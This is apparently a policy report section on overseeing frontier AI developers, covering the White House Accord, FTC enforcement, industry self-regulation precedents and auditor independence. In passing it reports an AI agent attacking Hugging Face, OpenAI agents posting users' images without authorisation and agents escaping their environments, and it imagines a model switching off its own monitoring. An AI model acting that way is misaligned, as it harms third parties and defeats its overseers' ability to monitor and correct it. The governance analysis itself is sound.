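The Paris call goes further than the Accord on openness. The most detailed account, ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), says the signatories agreed to publish model evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers also promised to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts test their models, and build in ways to shut the models down. Governments promised to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

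A shared repository would make it much easier to compare companies than it was for Wang and colleagues, who had to search hundreds of documents. But only "non-sensitive" results will go into it, and if developers decide what is sensitive, they could withhold the results that matter most. The Seoul commitments had a deadline, but Macron's office gave no timetable and no penalties, according to Libnanews (2026).

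### Whether the FTC can enforce a promise

The best defence of voluntary commitments is that breaking a public promise can be illegal. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the Accord lets companies adapt as the technology changes, while the Federal Trade Commission can punish those that break their commitments. It adds that outside audits would help courts distinguish recklessness from accident.

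The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 FTC policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. In 2014, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users by promising that their messages would disappear.

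Some promises under the Accord could meet this test. If a company announced in January that it had hired an external auditor when it hadn't, the statement would be false, and it might well be material to a bank deciding whose model to trust with its systems. The Accord says the four steps will give customers confidence in the technology, which makes it harder for a company to argue that customers weren't supposed to rely on them.

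A case about "robust" controls would be much harder, because the FTC would first have to show what the word means. To prove that a broken promise was deceptive, the FTC would normally have to show that the company either never intended to keep it or let customers believe it was still keeping it. A company that openly announces a weaker policy, as Anthropic did in February, is therefore fairly safe from a deception claim.

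Deception law is also a poor fit because it protects customers who relied on a false claim, and Hugging Face was not attacked because it had believed something OpenAI said. The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices that cause substantial harm which consumers can't reasonably avoid. An attack by an AI agent might fit that category better, but an unfairness case doesn't require a promise, so the Accord would add little to it.

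Penalties are slow because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order and can seek fines if the company later violates it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and in 2019 paid $5 billion for violating it. In AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, says the time between generations of AI models is "measured in weeks". He calls the Accord "no substitute for hard law".

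It is also unclear how independent the enforcer would be. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. So does Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon memo against Anthropic. Ferguson would have to decide whether to sue companies over an agreement that his task force is helping them carry out, and a lawsuit would publicize the failure of the president's policy. Cato has the opposite worry, that officials could use the Accord to punish a company they dislike because it doesn't define a breach or specify the sanctions.

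The FTC confirmed on 30 September, the day after the Accord was signed, that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. AI Central reports that the investigation was already weeks old, so it can't have begun as an attempt to enforce the Accord. The FTC is examining what the companies disclosed about their agents and how they contained them, and it plans to demand documents and testimony from executives. AI Central also reports that OpenAI's agents posted users' images on public websites without the company's knowledge. That could give the FTC a more conventional case, because it could compare what happened with what OpenAI had told users about their privacy.

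State attorneys general could also act as enforcers, alongside the FTC. They can sue under their states' own laws against deceptive business practices, and they don't need the White House's permission to do so.

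## What self-regulation and shared standards achieved in other industries

AI companies' voluntary commitments are only a few years old, which is too recent to compare the accident records of companies that made them and companies that didn't. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities, aircraft manufacturers and timber companies have worked under shared standards or delegated checks for decades. Researchers and official investigators have studied whether pollution, accidents or deforestation fell as a result.

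### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public blamed the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

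*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes its rules. Six codes listed more than 100 management practices, on matters from preventing pollution to dealing with neighbours, but did not specify the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could in principle have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

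Supporters hoped that companies would shame laggards in private meetings, teach one another cleaner methods and gradually come to care more about pollution. Sceptics expected some companies to join for the reputation and skip the expensive work.

### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox could test this because American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They used reports covering 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

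The companies in the programme in 1990 tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than others in the same line of business. Over the next six years they improved no faster than non-members, and by some calculations more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that membership had not caused.

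Comparing members with non-members can mislead because companies choose whether to join, which creates what statisticians call selection effects. Suppose members cut their emissions by 4% a year and non-members by 6%. The programme may be useless, or companies with old, dirty plants may have joined because they needed help, and would have managed only 2% without it. The comparison can also make a programme look more effective than it is, if companies that already plan to clean up join for the publicity.

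King and Lenox tried to remove them by comparing each company's record before and after it joined or left. The members' disadvantage was then no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left during those years, so the test had little data.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, approached the problem differently, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. A company joins on behalf of all its plants, so conditions at one plant can bring another into the programme. In an earlier draft, they use Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs the company less, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar non-member plants comes closer to an experiment.

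One study found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to an equivalent plant outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of reductions.

Knowledge sharing between a company's plants can't explain why members did worse. If Dow's engineers took what they learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, the Louisiana plant would be cleaner and membership would look better than it was. The exact size of the effect is less certain. The earlier draft, with fewer plants, found no reduction on average and an increase of 7% to 9% in some calculations of air pollution relative to plant size. Both versions found that membership did not reduce pollution.

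For accidents, however, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller figure, 0.66 per 100 plants. Even that reduction would save $180 million a year.

The contrast probably arises because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. Responsible Care seems to have helped companies do what they already had good reason to do. By the same logic, AI companies may cooperate well on preventing theft of their model weights, but much less well on preventing their agents from harming third parties.

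### What outside certification added

The chemical industry responded to the research by changing the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, an independent auditor had to certify every member's management system. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first audits and must renew the certificate every three years.

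*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at other plants over the same period. If both groups had cut their emissions by 10%, for example, the estimated effect of certification would have been zero. The study found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar method on 1,136 facilities and found no detectable effect on accidents.

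Both studies may have missed a small improvement, particularly in accidents, which are rare. Certification also had less to add by then, because government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues. The draft also points out that auditors check whether a company has procedures for setting and pursuing environmental goals, so a company can pass without cutting its emissions. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for AI has the same limitation.

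The American Chemistry Council now publishes more data on its Responsible Care programme. According to its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024), nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. Since 2017 members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45%, but their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2% and the number of facilities reporting them by 14%. Without figures for similar non-members, nobody can tell how much the programme contributed to these changes.

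### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The most admired example of self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in December 1979. In March of that year, a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had partly melted down. A presidential commission then called for strict public regulation and told the industry to set and police its own standards as well. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, credits INPO with a large part in transforming the safety of American plants. His title refers to the utilities' discovery that an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin all of them.

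INPO inspects every plant about every two years. In 2010 a team had about 20 members. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third worked at other companies' plants and joined for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing up and discussing their findings. The members from other companies' plants also took good ideas back with them.

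INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5, which meant the plant should shut down. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and read out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. About four plants in ten got a 1, and INPO congratulated them at a dinner afterwards. It kept the other grades from the public.

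A poor grade also meant higher insurance premiums. The utilities jointly own a company that insures their plants against damage and interruptions, and it could see the grades and charged safer plants less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show it had equally good oversight or risk losing this insurance, and by 2010 none had left.

INPO pays well enough to attract skilled inspectors. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, about ten times the maximum Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor in 2024. INPO also stays out of politics. Jim Ellis, then its president, said in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* that INPO "cannot act as an advocate for the nuclear power industry". A chemical trade association that both lobbies for its members and polices them has more trouble convincing outsiders.

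### The regulator behind the institute

Industry leaders tend to credit the private part of this system. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and tough, confidential inspections rather than to federal authority or penalties.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that federal authority mattered a great deal, even though INPO supplied much of the expertise and peer pressure. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and letters for over two years. The plant closed only in 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered it to. The owner then wrote a plan for reopening. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO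 harshly criticised the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

King and Lenox recount that Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and alerts it to serious problems at particular plants, so a utility that ignores INPO knows the NRC may step in.

Ellis said that a typical reactor produced 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. The average reactor went from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six. Output is mainly a commercial measure, but fewer emergency shutdowns and lower exposure are signs of better operation.

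It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell report that after Three Mile Island the NRC also increased its inspections, demanded more detailed reports and closed several plants for years. Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this often happens in concentrated industries, and it would happen in AI if every leading developer joined the same body.

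Rees thought INPO also benefited from weak competition, since most utilities were local monopolies with regulated prices. That changed around 2000, when about half the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. The economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the rest in a 2014 study and found that safety improved after the transfers. So competition didn't ruin the system, although INPO had been at work for two decades by then.

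The system has also failed badly. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaks had severely corroded the lid of its reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the plant postpone a shutdown needed for an inspection, and INPO's regular visits had not prevented the damage.

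INPO's secrecy makes such failures harder for the public to anticipate. A campaign group founded by Ralph Nader obtained what it said were confidential INPO reports for 1992 and 1993, and claimed that they conflicted with the NRC's findings. The NRC replied that INPO looks at more than safety and so naturally lists more problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. Outsiders couldn't settle the argument without seeing the reports. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but the public has to trust that somebody acts on what the staff say.

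### Boeing and the 737 MAX

INPO's inspectors come from outside the plant they inspect, whereas aircraft certification in the United States relies partly on the manufacturer's employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new aircraft is safe but lacks the staff to check every component, so it authorises some of Boeing's engineers to approve designs and test results on its behalf. Boeing pays these engineers, but they answer to the FAA for this part of their work.

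Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Boeing had added the software because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and the pilots' manuals didn't mention it.

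The Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published the most detailed American investigation in September 2020. They found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react within four seconds. Some engineers authorised to act for the FAA knew of the test, but the staff found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

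Those engineers worked for a company that was rushing to compete with Airbus, which was already selling a rival aircraft. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Drawing attention to a powerful new system could have made that training necessary. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the authorised engineers who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

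An international panel of aviation authorities convened by the FAA reported in October 2019 that Boeing had given the agency information about MCAS in fragments, and that the agency hadn't fully understood how the system had changed during development. The panel thought FAA engineers would probably have examined MCAS much more closely if they had known the details. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines.

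The FAA also made serious mistakes. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed about three months later.

An advisory committee appointed by the Department of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound and had contributed to a very good safety record. The long-term figures support that. Major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold. The FAA relied on manufacturers' engineers for much of that time. The crashes show how delegation fails when the regulator learns about a new system mainly from the company seeking its approval.

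Congress kept the system but tightened it in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose systems like MCAS to the FAA, the agency has more say over which engineers act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those engineers can face fines. Embedded AI evaluators could come under the same pressure as Boeing's engineers if their pay or careers depend on the developer.

### Forty bodies with outside members

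Chemical companies, nuclear utilities and Boeing largely kept outsiders away from decisions. In multi-stakeholder initiatives, by contrast, companies write standards with campaign groups, and sometimes with governments or trade unions. The Global Network Initiative, for example, brings Google, Microsoft and other technology companies together with human rights groups to set principles on privacy and censorship.

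MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that grew out of a clinic at Harvard Law School, reviewed 40 leading multi-stakeholder initiatives in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). It concluded that these initiatives can build trust and start useful conversations but don't hold companies accountable, protect people from abuse or get victims a remedy. Only 13% had members of the affected communities on their governing bodies, and campaign groups usually spoke for those communities. Most initiatives had weak means of detecting abuses and few ways of punishing them.

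The review is better evidence about how these bodies work than about what they achieve. It examined their rules and drew on research and the organisation's experience, but it didn't compare companies that joined with similar companies that didn't, so an initiative with weak powers on paper could still have changed some companies' behaviour. The review is most convincing on accountability, because a body that can't investigate a complaint or impose a consequence barely counts as a forum in Bovens's sense.

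### Equal votes in the forest

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, gives outsiders much more power than most of these bodies. Each member belongs to an environmental, social or economic chamber, and each chamber has a third of the votes regardless of its size. Timber companies therefore can't outvote everyone else by sending more people, as companies can in many national standards committees. A forest owner who meets the FSC's standards can put its label on timber after a visit from an outside auditor.

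The selection problem arises here too, because well-managed forests qualify for certification more easily. Allen Blackman, Leonard Goff and Marisol Rivera Planter addressed it in a 2018 study of Mexico by tracking certified forests and similar uncertified ones from 2001 to 2012. They found no evidence that certification slowed deforestation, possibly because well-run forests were already losing few trees.

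Daniela Miteva, Colby Loucks and Subhrendu Pattanayak found in 2015 that certifying forests in Indonesia had reduced deforestation by five percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Villages near certified forests had about a third fewer respiratory infections than they would have had without certification. But certified forests also had more gaps inside them, and certification had no clear effect on fires.

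The standards protect wildlife as well as trees. A 2024 study in *Nature* used camera traps in 14 logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. It recorded far more large mammals in certified areas than in uncertified ones, probably because certified companies close old logging roads and restrict hunting. The study compared areas at one point in time, so differences that existed before certification could explain part of the gap.

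Together these studies suggest that a standard in which outsiders have real votes can improve actual conditions, but not everywhere. The FSC can't make anyone join. Its certificates cover only about 4% of the world's forest, and a company that finds its rules too strict can apply to a rival scheme, such as the one the American forest products industry started in the 1990s. Giving outsiders votes doesn't guarantee their support either. Greenpeace International, one of the FSC's founding members, left in 2018 because it thought the FSC did too little to protect forests in high-risk regions.

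### Which conditions mattered

Andrew King, who wrote the chemical study with Lenox, argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes have impartial checks on compliance and some outside threat to discipline members. The table compares the cases on these and similar conditions.

| Programme | Penalties | Public regulator behind it | Outsiders with votes | Published results | Shared reputation | Outcome |
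|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Expulsion, in theory | Enforced pollution law, not the codes | No | Toxic releases, as the law required | Strong | No less pollution than similar non-members; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Expulsion, in theory | Law now covered most of the original activities | No | Toxic releases and some company data | Strong | No detectable gain from certification |
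| INPO | Peer pressure, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Yes, and it could close a plant | No | No | Very strong | Large improvement, partly the regulator's work |
| Boeing's delegated certification | Fines or loss of delegated powers | Yes, but it relied on Boeing's information | No | Little | Partial | Long fall in accidents, then 346 deaths |
| Forest Stewardship Council | Loss of the certificate | Varies by country | Yes, two-thirds of them | Summaries of audits | Weak | No effect on deforestation in Mexico; a reduction in Indonesia |
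| Frontier AI, December 2026 | None under the White House Accord | Strong in the EU, weak in the US | None in the companies' own bodies | Mostly what companies choose to release | Partial | Too early to tell |

Five programmes are too few to show which condition matters most, and their outcomes aren't directly comparable. But the table rules out some simple theories. A shared reputation wasn't enough to make Responsible Care's members cut pollution faster. Outsiders' votes and published results aren't essential, since INPO improved safety without either. A public regulator isn't enough, since INPO and Boeing both had one behind them, with different results.

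INPO and Boeing differed in who did the checking. INPO sent people from other companies, and the NRC stationed its own inspectors at the plants, so two separate groups might find a problem that a utility hid. At Boeing, the people who knew most about MCAS worked for the company that wanted the aircraft certified, and the FAA had few other ways to learn what they knew.

### How far the comparison reaches frontier AI

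Frontier AI resembles the nuclear industry of 1979 in some useful ways. The White House Accord has six signatories, fewer than the 26 utilities whose executives met privately at INPO, so each could easily monitor the others. The companies can afford good inspectors. They also share a reputation to some extent, since the attack on Hugging Face led to demands for rules on all of them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that an entire industry often suffers for one firm's failure, which gives the other firms a reason to restrain it.

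That reason is weaker for AI companies. Anthropic can win customers from OpenAI after an OpenAI accident, whereas electricity customers couldn't switch to a rival nuclear utility that advertised itself as safer. AI developers also already compete fiercely, unlike the utilities of 1979. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic for two weeks would learn secrets worth billions of dollars. An INPO for AI would therefore need mostly permanent staff, or people from universities and other industries, so it would lose some of the exchange of ideas that made INPO useful.

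The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also start without INPO's means of pressure. No American agency can close an AI laboratory as the NRC can close a reactor. AI developers also have no joint insurer, as nuclear utilities do, that bases premiums on safety grades. They could create one, but the nuclear insurer mainly covers damage to the utilities' own plants. A similar AI insurer would do little about harm to outsiders unless it covered that too. King and Lenox point out that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another, so the authority might struggle to impose penalties even if its members wanted them.

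AI changes too fast for INPO's two-year inspection schedule. A reactor runs for decades and changes little between inspections, but an AI company may release several generations of models in two years, so an inspector would have to follow development continuously.

Frontier AI also lacks good measures of safety. King and Lenox showed that Responsible Care's members weren't improving faster than other chemical firms. They could do so only because the law made every large factory report its toxic releases, whether or not it belonged to the programme. The nuclear industry counts emergency shutdowns, which are common enough to reveal a badly run plant long before any meltdown. An AI equivalent might be the number of times per million tasks that a company's agents leave the environment they are supposed to stay in. Developers would all have to count these escapes the same way and report them,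 including the harmless ones.

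## Whether auditors paid by the companies can hold them to account

A company's count of escaped agents would mean little unless someone outside the company checked it. The White House Accord, California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act give this kind of checking to outside auditors but let each developer hire its own. An auditor who depends on a developer for work has a reason not to upset it.

### How a strict auditor loses business

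A developer that hires its own auditor controls the contract, the fee and the auditor's access to models and staff. Suppose it is about to release a model:

1. The developer chooses among several auditors and has a fair idea of how strict each one is.
2. The auditor it hires finds that the model sometimes switches off its own monitoring. The tests are new, so the auditor could reasonably call this a serious danger or a matter for further study.
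3. If the auditor calls it a serious danger, the release slips by two months and the developer loses revenue.
4. The next year, the developer hires someone else, or keeps the auditor but shows it less.
5. Other auditors notice, and look a little less hard for problems that could delay a release.

Audits paid for by the companies can become lenient without anyone lying or taking a bribe, because lenient auditors win more work and strict ones lose business or become more lenient. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators already say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

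An auditor that refuses payment from the companies it assesses removes only part of its conflict of interest. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the nonprofit accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and free use of their models. A company that disliked a report could withdraw both.

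Other ties can make an auditor less critical. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many qualified testers used to work for AI companies and may still hold shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope for a job at a company they assess.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of whether these incentives matter comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat requires plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures the plant's air and water pollution and sends the results to the state's Pollution Control Board, which can order a plant to close.

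The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board on a two-year experiment, which they published in 2013. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool, not from the plant.
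- Independent engineers went back to some plants, chosen at random, and repeated the auditor's measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't.

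Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported more honestly under the new rules but still understated pollution at the plants that paid them directly. So the experiment didn't just replace dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

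The researchers tested the four changes together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The fixed fee was also higher than the usual price, which was often too low to pay for proper measurements. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from paying auditors enough to do the work.

### What AI regulators could copy

The common pool would be the easiest part to copy, since it needs only a way of collecting the money. Random assignment would be harder because there are few qualified evaluators and they specialise. A public body couldn't send an expert on biological weapons to study whether a model deceives its developer, but it could choose at random from the qualified groups in each field, excluding any with a tie to the company.

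Back-checks, in which a second evaluator repeats a random sample of the first one's tests on the same version of the model, could also work if the developer has kept that version and its records. The sample can be fairly small. If each result independently had a one-in-five chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsified ten results would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked.

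More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter proposing changes that would make it easier for auditors to hold companies to account. They want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, Jefferson Public Radio reports. They also want evaluators to keep full editorial control.

But a pollution reading has a right answer and a legal limit, whereas two competent teams could study the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it might turn against its developer. A back-check would still expose an auditor who skipped a test or misreported its result, but it couldn't show which team was right about the danger.

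Gujarat's plants also had to admit the auditors and answer to a regulator that could shut them down. An American developer can refuse evaluators unless a state law requires an audit, and no federal agency can shut down its models. Honest reports would embarrass the developer, but they might not change its behaviour as much as they changed the plants'.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into bonds and paid rating agencies to grade them. The federal government recognised the agencies and required some investors to rely on their grades, but it barely supervised them. Nobody routinely repeated their work. A bank that disliked an agency's grade could hire another one.

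A federal commission later found that Moody's had given its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the securities it had given that grade in 2006. Bad economic models and a nationwide fall in house prices explain some of these mistakes, but the agencies had little reason to look for them because banks could shop around for a grade.

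The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that licensed AI verifiers would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost. The market wouldn't correct this, because some customers would see a lenient verifier as a sign that a developer was concentrating on useful features. A company that buys an AI model has less reason to want strict checks than a building's owner has to want strict fire inspections, because most of the risk from the model falls on others.

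He also thinks that penalties come too late to deter anyone. The rating agencies earned fees for years before the crash, and the eventual penalties never threatened their survival. The threat of losing a licence has the same problem for verifiers. Suppose leniency earns a verifier an extra $5 million a year, losing its licence would cost it $50 million, and money a year from now is worth 10% less than money today. If the government is certain to catch the verifier but takes ten years, the extra income is worth about $29 million today and the penalty only $17 million, so leniency is profitable. If the government catches it after one year, the extra income is worth less than $5 million today and the penalty about $45 million.

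Financial auditors don't offer much reassurance either. Enron paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as audits, and Andersen missed or ignored one of the largest frauds in American history. Clients then abandoned Andersen, but only after Enron's employees had lost their jobs and pensions. Scholl adds that an accounting firm that worked for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

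Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues the opposite. According to Scholl, he thinks independent verifiers could "insulate the facts" about a model from politics. The government would set the safety standard, and experts would report whether a model met it, so an official who wanted to favour or punish a company would find it harder to dispute the result. Scholl doubts this, because solid evidence of their safety hasn't kept vaccines out of politics.

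Freedman agrees with Scholl that relying on clients for income is dangerous. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators would have an incentive to "start rubber-stamping stuff". But they disagree about whether a licence that the government can revoke solves the problem. Freedman's organisation, Fathom, helped to draft the FRONTIER Act, so he is also defending its work.

The rating agencies show the danger of a government recognising private checkers without supervising them. A licence should work better if officials test verifiers often and punish bad work quickly. Scholl objects that random assignment, the usual remedy, would remove the incentive to invent better tests, but Gujarat's randomly assigned auditors could still earn more by being accurate. A regulator could likewise reward AI verifiers for finding flaws that others had missed.

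### What Illinois and California require

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. From 2028, auditors must check each year whether each developer followed its own safety plan. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the law.

The law sets few requirements for who may do this work. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, show competence and include or consult people with technical expertise in frontier safety. The developer can't hire an auditor if the two share a financial interest. James and Chase Malackowski, in an article republished by The Korea Times, point out that the law creates no licence, register or board that could discipline a bad auditor. They run a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from a larger profession with formal qualifications.

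Few organisations fit the description. Accounting firms know how to check whether a company followed a written plan, but know less about frontier models. Specialist evaluators understand the models but don't usually carry out compliance audits, and many already work with the companies they would examine. The Malackowskis think the law forbids such relationships. They may be reading it too broadly, since the rule they describe concerns financial interests and some evaluators work without pay. Courts may have to decide whether free use of a company's models counts as a financial interest.

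California's AB 1405 is stricter about independence. According to Mondaq, nobody in California may sell or carry out an audit covered by the law without registering with the state from January 2029. It covers audits of the controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The main rules are:

- An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
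- It can't evaluate its own earlier work.
- It can't assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client company in the previous 12 months.
- Its report must describe the limits of the audit and the steps needed to fix any problems. It must keep its records for at least ten years.

The state can investigate an auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general. This is much more than Illinois offers. But the 12-month rule covers people who move from a developer to its auditor, not those who hope to move the other way. The developer also still picks and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old rules.

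### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI have done more than the law requires by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the designs of Anthropic's models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access.

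| Tier | Access | Who decides what the evaluator publishes | Evaluator named in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | The evaluator, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge | None |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | As in tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic at first wanted more control over what evaluators published because it feared they would reveal trade secrets. Its final terms with METR are fairly generous. Anthropic can't suppress a finding just because it is embarrassing, and readers will at least know if something has been left out.

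Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company. METR pays for its own work and doesn't need Anthropic's money, having announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But Anthropic directly pays another evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to Accenture, a consulting firm that also earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron, where it could have lost consulting work if its audit had been harsh.

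Two reports from 5 November show how METR uses its freedom, although the review behind them began before the embedding programme. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is decent evidence that an unpaid evaluator will publicly contradict a company it wants to work with again.

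The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have helped other developers speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible. A public body with its own access could check the redacted evidence without publishing it.

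No law requires Anthropic to keep METR in the building, whereas a bank can't send its supervisors home.

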